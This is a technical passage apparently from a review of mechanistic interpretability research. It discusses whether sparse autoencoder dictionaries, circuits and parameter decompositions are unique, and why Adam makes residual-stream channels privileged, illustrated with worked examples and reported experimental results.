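Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the SAE's loss, which has many local optima. These are solutions that no small change can improve, so training settles in whichever one it reaches first. This explanation concerns the training method, so a better dictionary may still exist that none of the runs found.

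### Dictionaries that come out the same each time

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) treats the instability as something researchers can reduce. It calls an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give approximately the same dictionary and the same strengths on each input, apart from the order and sign of the latents.

They need both requirements because two SAEs can have the same dictionary and still represent an input differently. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, ignoring their lengths. The vector $(3, 3)$ is three times the first plus three times the second, and it is also the third plus the fourth. Both representations use two entries, so neither is sparser. Nelson and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that even a perfectly stable dictionary does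 not guarantee stable strengths.

Nelson and colleagues also prove that the dictionary and the strengths become nearly unique under certain conditions. The SAE must reconstruct the activations accurately. For any two inputs, the entries active on either one must all be close to right angles with one another. The entries must also occur in enough different combinations and at varied enough strengths. Older theorems of this kind require the right-angle condition for every possible combination of entries, which is impractical to check. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that occur in the data, so they can estimate it for a trained SAE.

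They made three changes to the TopK design. They allowed negative strengths, so that one latent could represent both a direction and its opposite. They added a penalty on overlap between entries that are likely to be active together. Finally, they replaced the SAE's one-step encoder with one that refines its output over five steps.

For the first test, they generated data from 4,096 known random directions in 768 dimensions. For the second, they used real activations from Pythia-160M. The table shows how well pairs of SAEs with different seeds agreed. "Directions" is the average cosine similarity of matched latents. "Active latents" is the number of latents active in both SAEs on an input, divided by the number active in either.

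| SAE design | Synthetic data: directions | Synthetic data: active latents | Pythia-160M: directions | Pythia-160M: active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Overlap penalty added | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The standard design was at a disadvantage on the synthetic data, which contained negative strengths that it cannot represent with a single latent. But even the SAEs that allowed negative strengths agreed on only about half of their active latents, although a single dictionary had generated every vector. Better SAEs agreed almost perfectly. Disagreement between seeds therefore cannot show that there is no true dictionary.

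On Pythia-160M, the design that had been nearly perfect on synthetic data was the least stable of the four, even though it reconstructed the activations best. The most stable design was the one whose only change was to allow negative strengths. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining instability comes mostly from training difficulties, and add that their dictionaries may be too small. Someone who doubts that a true dictionary exists could reply that real activations, unlike the synthetic data, do not come from one. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

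Even perfect agreement between runs would not show that a dictionary was the true one. A method that always returned the neuron axes would produce the same dictionary on every run. If the sparsity penalty favours a "blue square" latent over separate latents for "blue" and "square", runs with different seeds might all learn the combination. Nelson and colleagues accept that agreement between runs is necessary for finding the true features but not sufficient.

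### Rival circuits in one small network

Researchers can test a proposed circuit by intervening on the network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether such tests rule out all but one explanation. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is an MLP, rather than a transformer, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

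Their first search began with the network's parts. They tested every possible subnetwork by deleting the rest of the network, and kept the 85 that still computed XOR without error. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose output matched the neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

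The second search began with an algorithm. For example, one can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate results. They tested each group with activation patching, checking whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. They found 159 ways to assign the intermediate results to groups of neurons that passed the test perfectly, with at least one for each algorithm.

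Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are undercounts, because in this experiment the search skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network. No network with a valid explanation had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

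Méloux and colleagues also looked at a larger MLP that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search all of it, but found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These totals make the problem look larger than it is, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. The first search also tests only whether a part of the network could do the job alone, not whether the full network relies on that part. But two different algorithms that both pass the same causal test on the same network are harder to explain away.

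The network's weights are fixed and fully known, so we know exactly what it computes at each step, but not which simpler description of that computation to give. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that would require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation was not enough to single one out, and they leave open whether any realistic test would be.

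### Attention patterns on bracket languages

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied a similar problem in small transformers that learned to produce correctly nested brackets, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". By "myopic" they mean methods that examine one component at a time, such as a single attention pattern or weight matrix.

A model has to identify the most recent unmatched opening bracket to choose the right closing bracket. A programmer would do this with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top of a list and removing it when its match arrives. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that focused on the last unmatched bracket, which suggested that transformers learn something like a stack.

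Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer can solve the task without such a pattern. The proof covers two-layer transformers in which the first layer passes on only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. Inserting a matched pair of brackets earlier in the text doesn't change the correct prediction. If each pair changed the second layer's attention output even slightly, enough pairs would overwhelm the information about the unmatched bracket. So in a model that is correct at every length, the contributions of the two matched brackets must cancel.

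Under some technical assumptions, this balance condition is necessary, and with a suitable MLP it is also sufficient. It places few limits on the attention pattern, and even a model that attends equally to every earlier position can satisfy it. Wen and colleagues also proved that two transformers that compute different functions can share a weight matrix, so you can't tell them apart by inspecting that matrix alone.

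Wen and colleagues then trained each architecture with 40 random seeds. The models were at least 97% accurate on sequences like those in training, but most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack. On one test sequence, the average squared difference between two models' patterns was 2.20, not far below the 2.85 for random patterns. When they fixed the first layer so that it passed on only type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24. Training can therefore produce much more similar patterns when the architecture is more constrained.

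Each seed produces a separately trained transformer, so the differences between seeds are not rival explanations of one network. Wen and colleagues say that their results do not contradict research that reconstructs a particular model's whole circuit. On sequences about 16 times longer than those in training, models that came closer to meeting the balance condition were more accurate, and training models to meet it more closely improved their accuracy. The condition depends on the embeddings and the attention matrices together, so looking at one attention pattern would miss it.

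### Using a basis that is not unique

A set of units can be useful without being the only correct one. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, Bricken and colleagues were able to change a model's output with their Arabic latent, and this would have worked even if another dictionary could divide the activations differently.

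Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. When they used a single latent to predict properties such as the sentiment of an Amazon review, the best size depended on the dataset. Larger dictionaries tended to be worse at removing one concept without disturbing others, though the decline was not steady. Stability may not matter much for such tasks. In a test of how well SAEs pick up concepts chosen in advance, all four designs that Nelson and colleagues compared were between 90.6% and 90.9% accurate.

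Other purposes require a more complete dictionary. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a complete list of a model's features would let researchers verify that it will never lie. A dictionary that misses interpretable features cannot support that guarantee. Training more dictionaries helps only slowly. As Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries from more random seeds, the share of latents found in just one dictionary kept falling, but the trend suggested it would level off above zero.

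Nelson and colleagues argue that if two SAEs point to two different mechanisms, they cannot both be right. That follows only if the descriptions conflict. A dictionary containing "blue square" and another containing "blue" and "square" may both describe the activations accurately. They would conflict over how the network uses the activations if, for example, a later neuron fired for blue squares but not for other blue things or other squares. To check this, a researcher has to look at what the later layers read, which the activations alone do not show.

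## The view that the real units are in the weights

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) use cases like the blue square to argue that decomposing one layer's activations in isolation will probably give the wrong features. They distinguish features of the activations, which describe how the activations are distributed, from features of the model, which the network uses in its computations. Researchers who hold this view look for the units in the weights because the weights determine what the network does with any input.

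### Structure that the network ignores

Activations are transformed data, so they carry patterns from the data that the network may never use. Suppose a network takes two numbers as input, and all its inputs lie on a complicated curve. Even if the network processes the two numbers separately, someone who studied its activations would find the curve and might think the network uses it.

A network's own computation also creates structure in the activations that later steps don't use. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine ten ReLU neurons that together approximate $x^2$. The next step uses only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space, the weighted sum that gives $x^2$. An SAE trained on the ten neurons would return several directions, and probably not that one. If $x^2$ were the only output, a researcher could find the right direction from the next weight matrix. This would be much harder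 if thousands of such circuits shared the same neurons. The unused directions might also look interpretable, because each would be loosely connected to some real task.

These invented examples show how activation-based methods can fail, but not how often they do. One of the post's authors agreed in the comments that the argument isn't conclusive. The main remedies the post suggests are using information from more than one layer and decomposing the weights directly.

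### The Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, had already tried using the next layer to choose new axes for a layer's activations. Their method first finds the directions along which the activations vary, drops those with almost no variation, and rescales the rest to vary equally. It then measures how strongly each feature in the next layer responds to a small change in each direction. It uses these gradients to calculate axes ordered by their effect on the next layer, and drops any axis with almost no effect. For example, if the next layer depends only on $p + q$, the method keeps the axis along $p + q$ and drops the one along $p - q$. It repeats these steps for each layer, working backwards from the output.

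They hoped that each feature would then interact with only a few features in the next layer. For comparison, they used principal component analysis, which chooses axes only by how much the data varies along them.

The method did fairly well on two simple tasks. In five transformers trained to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, the new axes included about 3 irrelevant features in the middle layer, compared with 14 for the principal components. Interactions were sparser across the attention layer in all five models, but across the MLP in only three. The results were clearer for small MLPs trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. Interactions were sparser at every layer and with every seed, and a single direction in each layer separated animals from vehicles. When the researchers set this direction to its average value for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to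 54.6%. The intervention supplies part of the answer, but the improvement suggests that the network uses the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles.

The method achieved little on language models. In GPT-2 Small, the first four axes tracked the token's position, but most of the others the researchers looked at were hard to interpret. They could remove 80 to 95% of the interactions without raising the loss by more than 0.1, but they could remove nearly as many using principal components. In TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model, the interactions were consistently sparser than with principal components, but still fairly dense.

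One likely reason is superposition. The method allows no more features than there are dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this limit to test whether networks use a basis that is merely misaligned with the neurons. Networks trained on modular addition and CIFAR-10 may need few enough features to stay within the limit, but a language model may need more.

### How parameter decomposition works

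Parameter decomposition does not have this limit. It splits the trained weights into a sum of components, aiming for each input to need only a few of them. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs, 2025) describes the first two versions. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition splits the whole network into large components and selects those that most influence the network's output for each input. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition uses smaller components and trains a second network to estimate which ones an input needs.

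Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed a third version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), mostly at the company Goodfire. They write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta.$$

Each term $U_c V_c^\top$ is a subcomponent. It takes the dot product of the input with $V_c$ and adds that multiple of $U_c$ to the output. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. $\Delta$ is the difference between the matrix and the sum of its subcomponents, and training keeps it small.

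For each token, a second network gives every subcomponent a causal importance between 0 and 1. If the importance is 0, it should be possible to remove the subcomponent wholly or partly, in any combination with other unneeded ones, without changing the model's output. There are too many combinations to test them all, so training uses random ones and adversarial ones, which an optimiser selects to change the output as much as possible. Training also penalises total importance, so that each input needs few subcomponents.

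For a small example, take the French direction $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the code direction $v = (0.8, -0.6)$ from the two-channel stream described earlier. Suppose a matrix turns French into the output $(1, 0)$ and code into $(0, 1)$:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} u^\top + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} v^\top.$$

A French input of strength 5 is $(3, 4)$, and the output is $(5, 0)$. The code term contributes nothing because $v$ is at right angles to $u$, so removing or halving it doesn't change the output. If we split $W$ by columns instead, this input would need both terms, since $3 \times (0.6, 0.8) + 4 \times (0.8, -0.6) = (5, 0)$.

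An input with both French and code at strength 5 is $(7, 1)$, and the output is $(5, 5)$, which needs both terms. We could try to use one term instead by adding a third, $\tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}(u+v)^\top$, which produces $(5, 5)$ by itself, and treating the other two as unneeded on mixed inputs. This third term would be equivalent to a "blue square" latent. But removing any combination of unneeded terms must leave the output unchanged. If we remove only the code term, the French term stays and the output becomes $(10, 5)$, so the extra term fails the test.

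The whole matrix, treated as a single component, would pass every test of this kind, so the components also have to be simple. Restricting each one to a single input direction and a single output direction helps, but it isn't always enough. If French and code both led to the output $(1, 0)$, their two terms would add up to $\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}(u+v)^\top$, which still has only one input direction and one output direction. VPD therefore adds a penalty on frequent use. For a subcomponent that is fully needed on $n$ tokens in a batch, the penalty is proportional to $n \log_2(1+n)$. This expression is about 1,530 for one subcomponent needed on 200 tokens, but totals about 1,332 for two needed on 100 tokens each, so training tends to favor separate subcomponents.

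### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. They provided 38,912 subcomponents for its 24 weight matrices, and about 10,000 of these subcomponents ended up in use. Each token needed 205 on average.

They tested faithfulness by running the model on its subcomponents. The last column of the table gives the fraction of the original training that the model had completed when its loss matched the loss from this test.

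| Subcomponents left in place, without $\Delta$ | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The original model's loss is 2.71. Removing all the supposedly unneeded subcomponents raises the loss more than leaving them at random strengths does, so together they still help with prediction.

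Adversarial ablation did far more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when two models make identical predictions. It was 0.83 when the optimiser had 20 steps to find a harmful combination of ablations, 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. Setting all the weight matrices to zero gives about 67. The decomposition therefore doesn't fully meet its central requirement. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict, because an optimiser can also exploit random interference among unused parts of a valid decomposition, but it does not settle how much robustness is enough.

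Requiring robustness to adversarial ablation makes a large difference to the circuits that researchers find. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. The researchers found six subcomponents that were enough to make this prediction, and these raised the probability to 0.895. Adversarial ablation of the remaining subcomponents reduced it to below 0.0005, so other parts of the network also affect the prediction. When the researchers required the circuit to be robust to this ablation, it needed 150 subcomponents.

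Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. With the same number of active units, VPD increased the model's loss less than transcoders did. But VPD had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained on activations. When the training objectives matched, VPD was no longer clearly better, although it performed better when the test differed from the training objective. The two kinds of unit were about equally easy to interpret, as long as the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

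VPD and transcoders differed most clearly in feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD eight times as many subcomponents, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all of their latents at both sizes tested. This is evidence that the number of units VPD finds depends more on the network than on the size the researcher chooses.

But the number of units can be stable even when the units themselves differ between runs. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports that two full decompositions of this model with different seeds had an average best-match cosine similarity of 0.48 for output directions and 0.51 for input directions. Both are well above chance for vectors of this length, but below the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose required to count two SAE latents as shared.

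Vigouroux and Sharkey got closer agreement by decomposing only the parts that process chosen inputs, in this case "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". They then applied the method to a larger, 12-layer model, which completes these lines with "np" and "pd". When they swapped the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents, the model wrote "pd" for numpy and "np" for pandas, and its predictions on most other text barely changed. Training had not optimised for such swaps, so this is good evidence that the network causally uses these subcomponents. However, it is an easy case, involving short memorised phrases.

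The subcomponents don't match the network's built-in parts. In the second attention layer, every query and key subcomponent spanned more than one head. In transformers trained to have mostly zero weights, individual weights may be better units. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, found that 12 to 31% of single weights in such models had one short description of when they mattered.

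Bushnaq and colleagues say that components that meet all their requirements are strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms. They add in a footnote that this assumes such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

### Interference between units

Even if researchers had the right units, the connections between them might be hard to read. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied this problem at Anthropic in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder and calculated about 331 million of what they call virtual weights, each of which is the direct effect of one token, position or feature on one unit it feeds into.

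The network can't set all of its virtual weights independently. For example, the direct path from the current token to the next has a virtual weight for every pair of the 4,096 tokens, or about 16.8 million weights. These all come from two matrices with about a million entries each, because the path runs through a residual stream with 256 channels. Strengthening one connection can therefore strengthen others as a side effect.

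One such accident appeared when the model completed the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The token "IN" had its largest direct virtual weight to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other paths usually outweighed this connection, but it made the prediction worse whenever it had an effect. This example doesn't depend on a learned dictionary, because the units at both ends are tokens.

Turner, Wu and Batson scored each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness is how much removing the weight changes the model's predictions, and helpfulness is how much removing it raises the loss. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so a large weight did not necessarily have a real function. Effectiveness was a better guide, since the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01.

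That still left far too many weights to read. In a random sample, 47.6% of virtual weights were helpful on average. Even if only a tenth of the virtual weights were truly helpful, that would be 33 million, more than ten times the original model's parameter count. Turner and colleagues suspect that a different basis would need fewer connections. They also expect similar interference between VPD's subcomponents, since those communicate through the same residual stream. Weights, like activations, therefore contain structure that serves no purpose in the computation, and studying weights instead of activations doesn't remove the need to separate that structure from the useful part.

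### What determines the decomposition

Parameter decomposition rules out some of the alternatives that dictionary learning can't, such as the combined French and code term. But it also depends on the data. If French and code always occurred together in varying amounts, nearly every input would need both terms, and we could split $W$ in countless other ways with the same number of terms per input.

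Redundancy is another source of ambiguity. Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that networks sometimes have several mechanisms for one task. If either of two mechanisms is enough and having both makes no difference, a decomposition can label either one as needed and the other as removable, and both labellings pass every ablation test.

The choice of simplicity measure can also determine which units we find. If French and code never occur together, we can describe the earlier matrix, which gives $(1, 0)$ for both, with one term that reads $u + v$ or with two terms that read $u$ and $v$. Both descriptions add up to the same weights, pass the same ablation tests and need one term per input. The network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either, but VPD's penalty on frequent use favours two terms, while a penalty on the total number of terms would favour one.

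*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledges that it lacks a principled, general measure of how simple a component's computation is. VPD uses the number of directions and the frequency of use as substitutes, but a short description of the weights an input needs may not be a short description of what the network computes with them. The modest agreement between seeds could come from this loose definition, from redundancy or from imperfect training, and a better optimiser would help only with the last.

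## Does a transformer layer favour any directions?

We can answer part of this question with algebra alone. If we can replace one set of axes with another and adjust the weights so that the network computes exactly the same function, the layer's construction favours neither set. We can do this for any rotation of the residual stream, but MLP neurons allow only very limited changes of axes.

### Rotating the residual stream

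Suppose we rotate the residual stream, so that every vector $h$ becomes $Rh$, where $R^\top R = I$. To compensate, we replace each matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ that writes to the stream with $R W_{\text{out}}$, and each matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ that reads from it with $W_{\text{in}} R^\top$. The rotations cancel wherever one part reads what another has written:

$$(W_{\text{in}} R^\top)(R W_{\text{out}}) = W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}}.$$

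For a stream with two channels, take

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{\text{out}} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 4 & -3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{\text{in}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new matrices are

$$R W_{\text{out}} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & -5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{\text{in}} R^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 1.4 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix},$$

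and both versions of $W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}}$ equal $\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 7 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$. If the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ are the French and code directions from the earlier example, each residual channel responds to both features before the rotation and to only one after it, although the network computes the same function.

If the layer had no normalisation, we could stretch the stream as well as rotate it. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. The root mean square is 3.54 for both $(3, 4)$ and its rotated version $(5, 0)$, because rotation preserves length, but stretching would change it. Standard layer normalisation first subtracts the mean of the entries, which turns $(3, 4)$ into $(-0.5, 0.5)$ and $(5, 0)$ into $(2.5, -2.5)$. These have different lengths, so this step depends on the channel axes. Layer normalisation also multiplies each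 channel by its own learned scale. If we fold the mean subtraction and the scales into the neighbouring matrices, as described earlier, every rotation is possible again.

### What neurons and attention heads allow

Rotating the input to ReLU neurons changes the result. Suppose two neurons receive $(3, -4)$ and output $(3, 0)$. If we apply the rotation $R$ first, they receive $(-1.4, -4.8)$ and output $(0, 0)$, and no later matrix can recover the 3.

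We can reorder the neurons without changing what the layer computes. Swapping them gives an input of $(-4, 3)$ and an output of $(0, 3)$, which the next matrix can swap back. We can also rescale a neuron by a positive number. If we double the first neuron's input, its output doubles too, and halving its column in the next matrix restores the original result. Multiplying by a negative number doesn't work, because it turns the 3 into a negative input, which the ReLU replaces with zero. With other activation functions, such as GELU, even positive rescaling changes what the layer computes.

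The neuron axes are special only because the activation function acts along them. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tests an activation function that acts along axes other than the ordinary coordinate axes. The network's activations clustered around the activation function's axes, with at most a slight tendency towards the ordinary ones.

Queries and keys have more freedom than neurons, because they affect attention only through their dot products. Rotating a head's queries and keys together leaves its attention unchanged. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports an experiment on copies of a language model that initially differed only by such rotations. After further training with Adam, merging the copies raised the loss by 0.85 to 1.19. Aligning each head with a fitted rotation before merging eliminated this increase. Two heads can therefore do the same thing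 even if their weights look unrelated when compared entry by entry.

### Why some residual channels stand out

Despite the residual stream's symmetry, Tim Dettmers found channels in large transformers with values up to 20 times larger than in any other channel. If training placed features in random directions, a large feature would instead spread over all $d$ channels, with about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size in each.

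In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in a model with about 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual channels. They measured how unevenly the model spreads each activation vector over the channels, using the kurtosis

$$\kappa = \frac{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^4}{\left(\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2\right)^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the entries $x_i$. A vector pointing in a random direction has a kurtosis of about 3, and a vector with a single non-zero entry has a kurtosis of about $d$. The model's kurtosis was far above 3 in most layers, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same activations. A high value is good evidence for special channels, but a value of 3 doesn't rule them out.

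They first suspected layer normalisation, the only step in a standard transformer's computation of the stream that depends on the channel axes. To test this, they trained a model that instead used RMSNorm with a single learned scale. It performed as well as the original, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

Another possible cause was rounding. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large features in separate channels. Elhage and colleagues tested this by rotating the trained RMSNorm model's matrices as described above. The changes in loss were tiny compared with the model's loss of 3.02, and much smaller than the differences between seeds.

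Rounding could still affect training, so they also trained models with fixed random rotations at every point where a layer reads from or writes to the stream. When all layers used the same rotation, the outliers disappeared from the stream but appeared in the rotated version that the layers work with. When each read and write had its own rotation, the outliers almost vanished. Both models performed as well as the original, so transformers don't need special channels. The outliers appear along the axes in which the layers store their weights, and become large only when all layers share those axes.

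This suggested that the cause was the Adam optimiser's separate scaling of each weight's update. Elhage and colleagues did not compare Adam with another optimiser, and they said that some unidentified mechanism might also be involved.

### Testing the optimiser

Two researchers later made this comparison in a 12-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories. They trained it once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which bases each step on a running average of recent gradients. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 in the Adam model and stayed at about zero in the SGD model. The SGD model needed about 16 times as many steps but reached the same loss, so it is a matched control.

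Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, found the same pattern in GPT-2 models. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp and about 3 with SGD. RMSProp scales each weight's update as Adam does but has no running average of the gradients. The SGD model predicted text worst, so this result is weaker evidence than the one with matched losses.

Kaul and colleagues also designed an optimiser, OrthoAdam, that rotates the gradients, applies Adam's rule along the rotated axes and rotates the resulting step back. Models trained with it performed as well as those trained with Adam but had no outliers. Combining OrthoAdam with a change to the softmax in attention reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1. Changing the softmax alone did not remove the outliers.

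The reason lies in how each optimiser treats a rotated gradient. SGD takes a step proportional to the gradient $g$. If we rotate the weights, the gradient and the step rotate with them, so training follows the same path in different coordinates. Adam instead updates each weight $w_i$ by

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i} + \epsilon},$$

where $m_i$ is a running average of that weight's gradient, $v_i$ is a running average of its square, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. At the first step, after Adam's usual correction for starting these averages at zero, the ratio is close to $+1$ or $-1$ for every weight that has a gradient.

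For example, suppose the gradient for two weights is $(3, 4)$. Apart from the learning rate and the minus sign, Adam's first step is $(1, 1)$. If we rotate the weights by $R$, the gradient becomes $(5, 0)$ and the step becomes $(1, 0)$. Rotating this step back gives $(0.6, 0.8)$, which points in a different direction from $(1, 1)$. So Adam's path through training depends on the axes in which we store the weights. This explains how Adam can make the channel axes special, but not why a few channels grow so large.

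Adam's dependence on these axes also affects how quickly a model learns. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2024) trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 while applying Adam along randomly rotated axes. Rotating all the weights together slowed training by 16%, but rotating only among the weights that lead into the same neuron caused no slowdown. This fits Elhage and colleagues' finding that models with rotated streams train normally, because they rotated only the residual channels and did not mix weights from different neurons or layers. Training was faster along axes that Zhang and colleagues calculated from the gradients than along the ordinary axes.

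An axis can affect optimisation without representing anything about the input. Kaul and colleagues found that the outliers occur in the same channels regardless of the text, and suspect that these channels don't correspond to any meaningful feature. OrthoAdam models perform well, which supports this. However, a channel with a large average value could still carry information in smaller variations around that average. *S2D* (2026), a paper on making models easier to compress, treats the main directions in the weights as meaningful and their extreme sizes as mostly a product of the optimiser.

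### Singular vectors of attention heads

Trained weights can also single out directions that don't line up with any channel. When a head compares a query position, whose stream vector is $r$, with a key position, whose stream vector is $s$, its score before scaling is $r^\top \Omega s$, where $\Omega = W_Q^\top W_K$. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into separate terms:

$$\Omega = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top, \qquad r^\top \Omega s = \sum_k \sigma_k (u_k \cdot r)(v_k \cdot s).$$

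The vectors $u_k$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $v_k$. The $k$-th term multiplies the query's component along $u_k$ by the key's component along $v_k$, and the singular value $\sigma_k$ sets the term's strength. If we rotate the stream, the singular vectors rotate with it and all the scores stay the same. Rotating the head's queries and keys together doesn't change $\Omega$. The singular vectors therefore depend on what the head does and not on the coordinates we use to describe it.

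Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, asked whether these vectors match features. They added an attention head to the toy model of superposition, with 20 features in 10 dimensions, and trained it to attend when one chosen feature was present in the query and another in the key. After training, $\Omega$ had one large singular value, and its two singular vectors matched the two features. Both features had become orthogonal to all the others. In a larger model, with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head learned 20 such pairs, and all 40 features matched singular vectors.

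They also proved that the match is exact for a single pair when the features are spread evenly in all directions, and approximate when features overlap only slightly. But if two pairs have equal singular values, we can rotate their singular vectors together without changing $\Omega$, so the decomposition is not unique. In the larger model, the researchers gave every pair a different target strength. A head also has no more singular vectors with non-zero strength than it has dimensions, so when it uses more features than that, some features have to share singular vectors.

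Nobody knows a language model's correct features beforehand, so Franco and colleagues tested a prediction. If a head responds to only a few features, and these match its singular vectors, then a few terms in the sum should account for most of its preference for one position over the others. They looked at heads in Pythia-160M that belong to a known circuit for completing a sentence with the right person's name. In these heads, one to four terms were typically enough. When they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, a few terms were no longer enough.

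The control shows that a low-rank matrix alone doesn't explain the sparsity. But Franco and colleagues did not observe the features themselves, and some heads were much less sparse than others. They also mention that some singular vectors may match a direction that many features share rather than a single feature.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) uses "privileged" in another sense. It describes the stream relative to the output direction of the token the model is about to predict, so the reference direction changes with the text. Guda removed this direction and then repeatedly scrambled the directions with the most remaining variance. This changed the first generated token for 64% of prompts, whereas scrambling random directions took about 23 tokens on average to have an effect. The comparison is uneven because scrambling high-variance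 directions also moves the activations further.

### Whether the raw channels are already features

In *Bag of Dims*, Nalagatla claims that the raw channels already provide a feature basis, so researchers don't need to look for special directions. On this account, the sign of each channel's value carries content and its size shows confidence. To find a feature such as "animal", Nalagatla takes 50 animal tokens and selects the channels whose signs best separate them from the rest of the vocabulary. Any other token's score is the share of these channels that have the expected sign.

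Nalagatla tested 175 categories in four language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. On average, the method ranked a token from the category above one from outside it 97.5% to 99.3% of the time, depending on the model. Randomly chosen sets of tokens and models with random weights gave much weaker results, so the patterns come from training. Flipping the signs of the selected channels near the end of the network made the model much less likely to predict tokens from the category, while flipping the same number of random channels had almost no effect.

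These results don't show that the channel axes are special. The flips began to work only when they covered about 200 to 500 channels. The features that Nalagatla's method found without labels in the smallest model used about 900 of its 2,560 channels on average. A pattern of plus and minus signs across hundreds of channels is a direction in the stream, and it doesn't give each feature its own channel.

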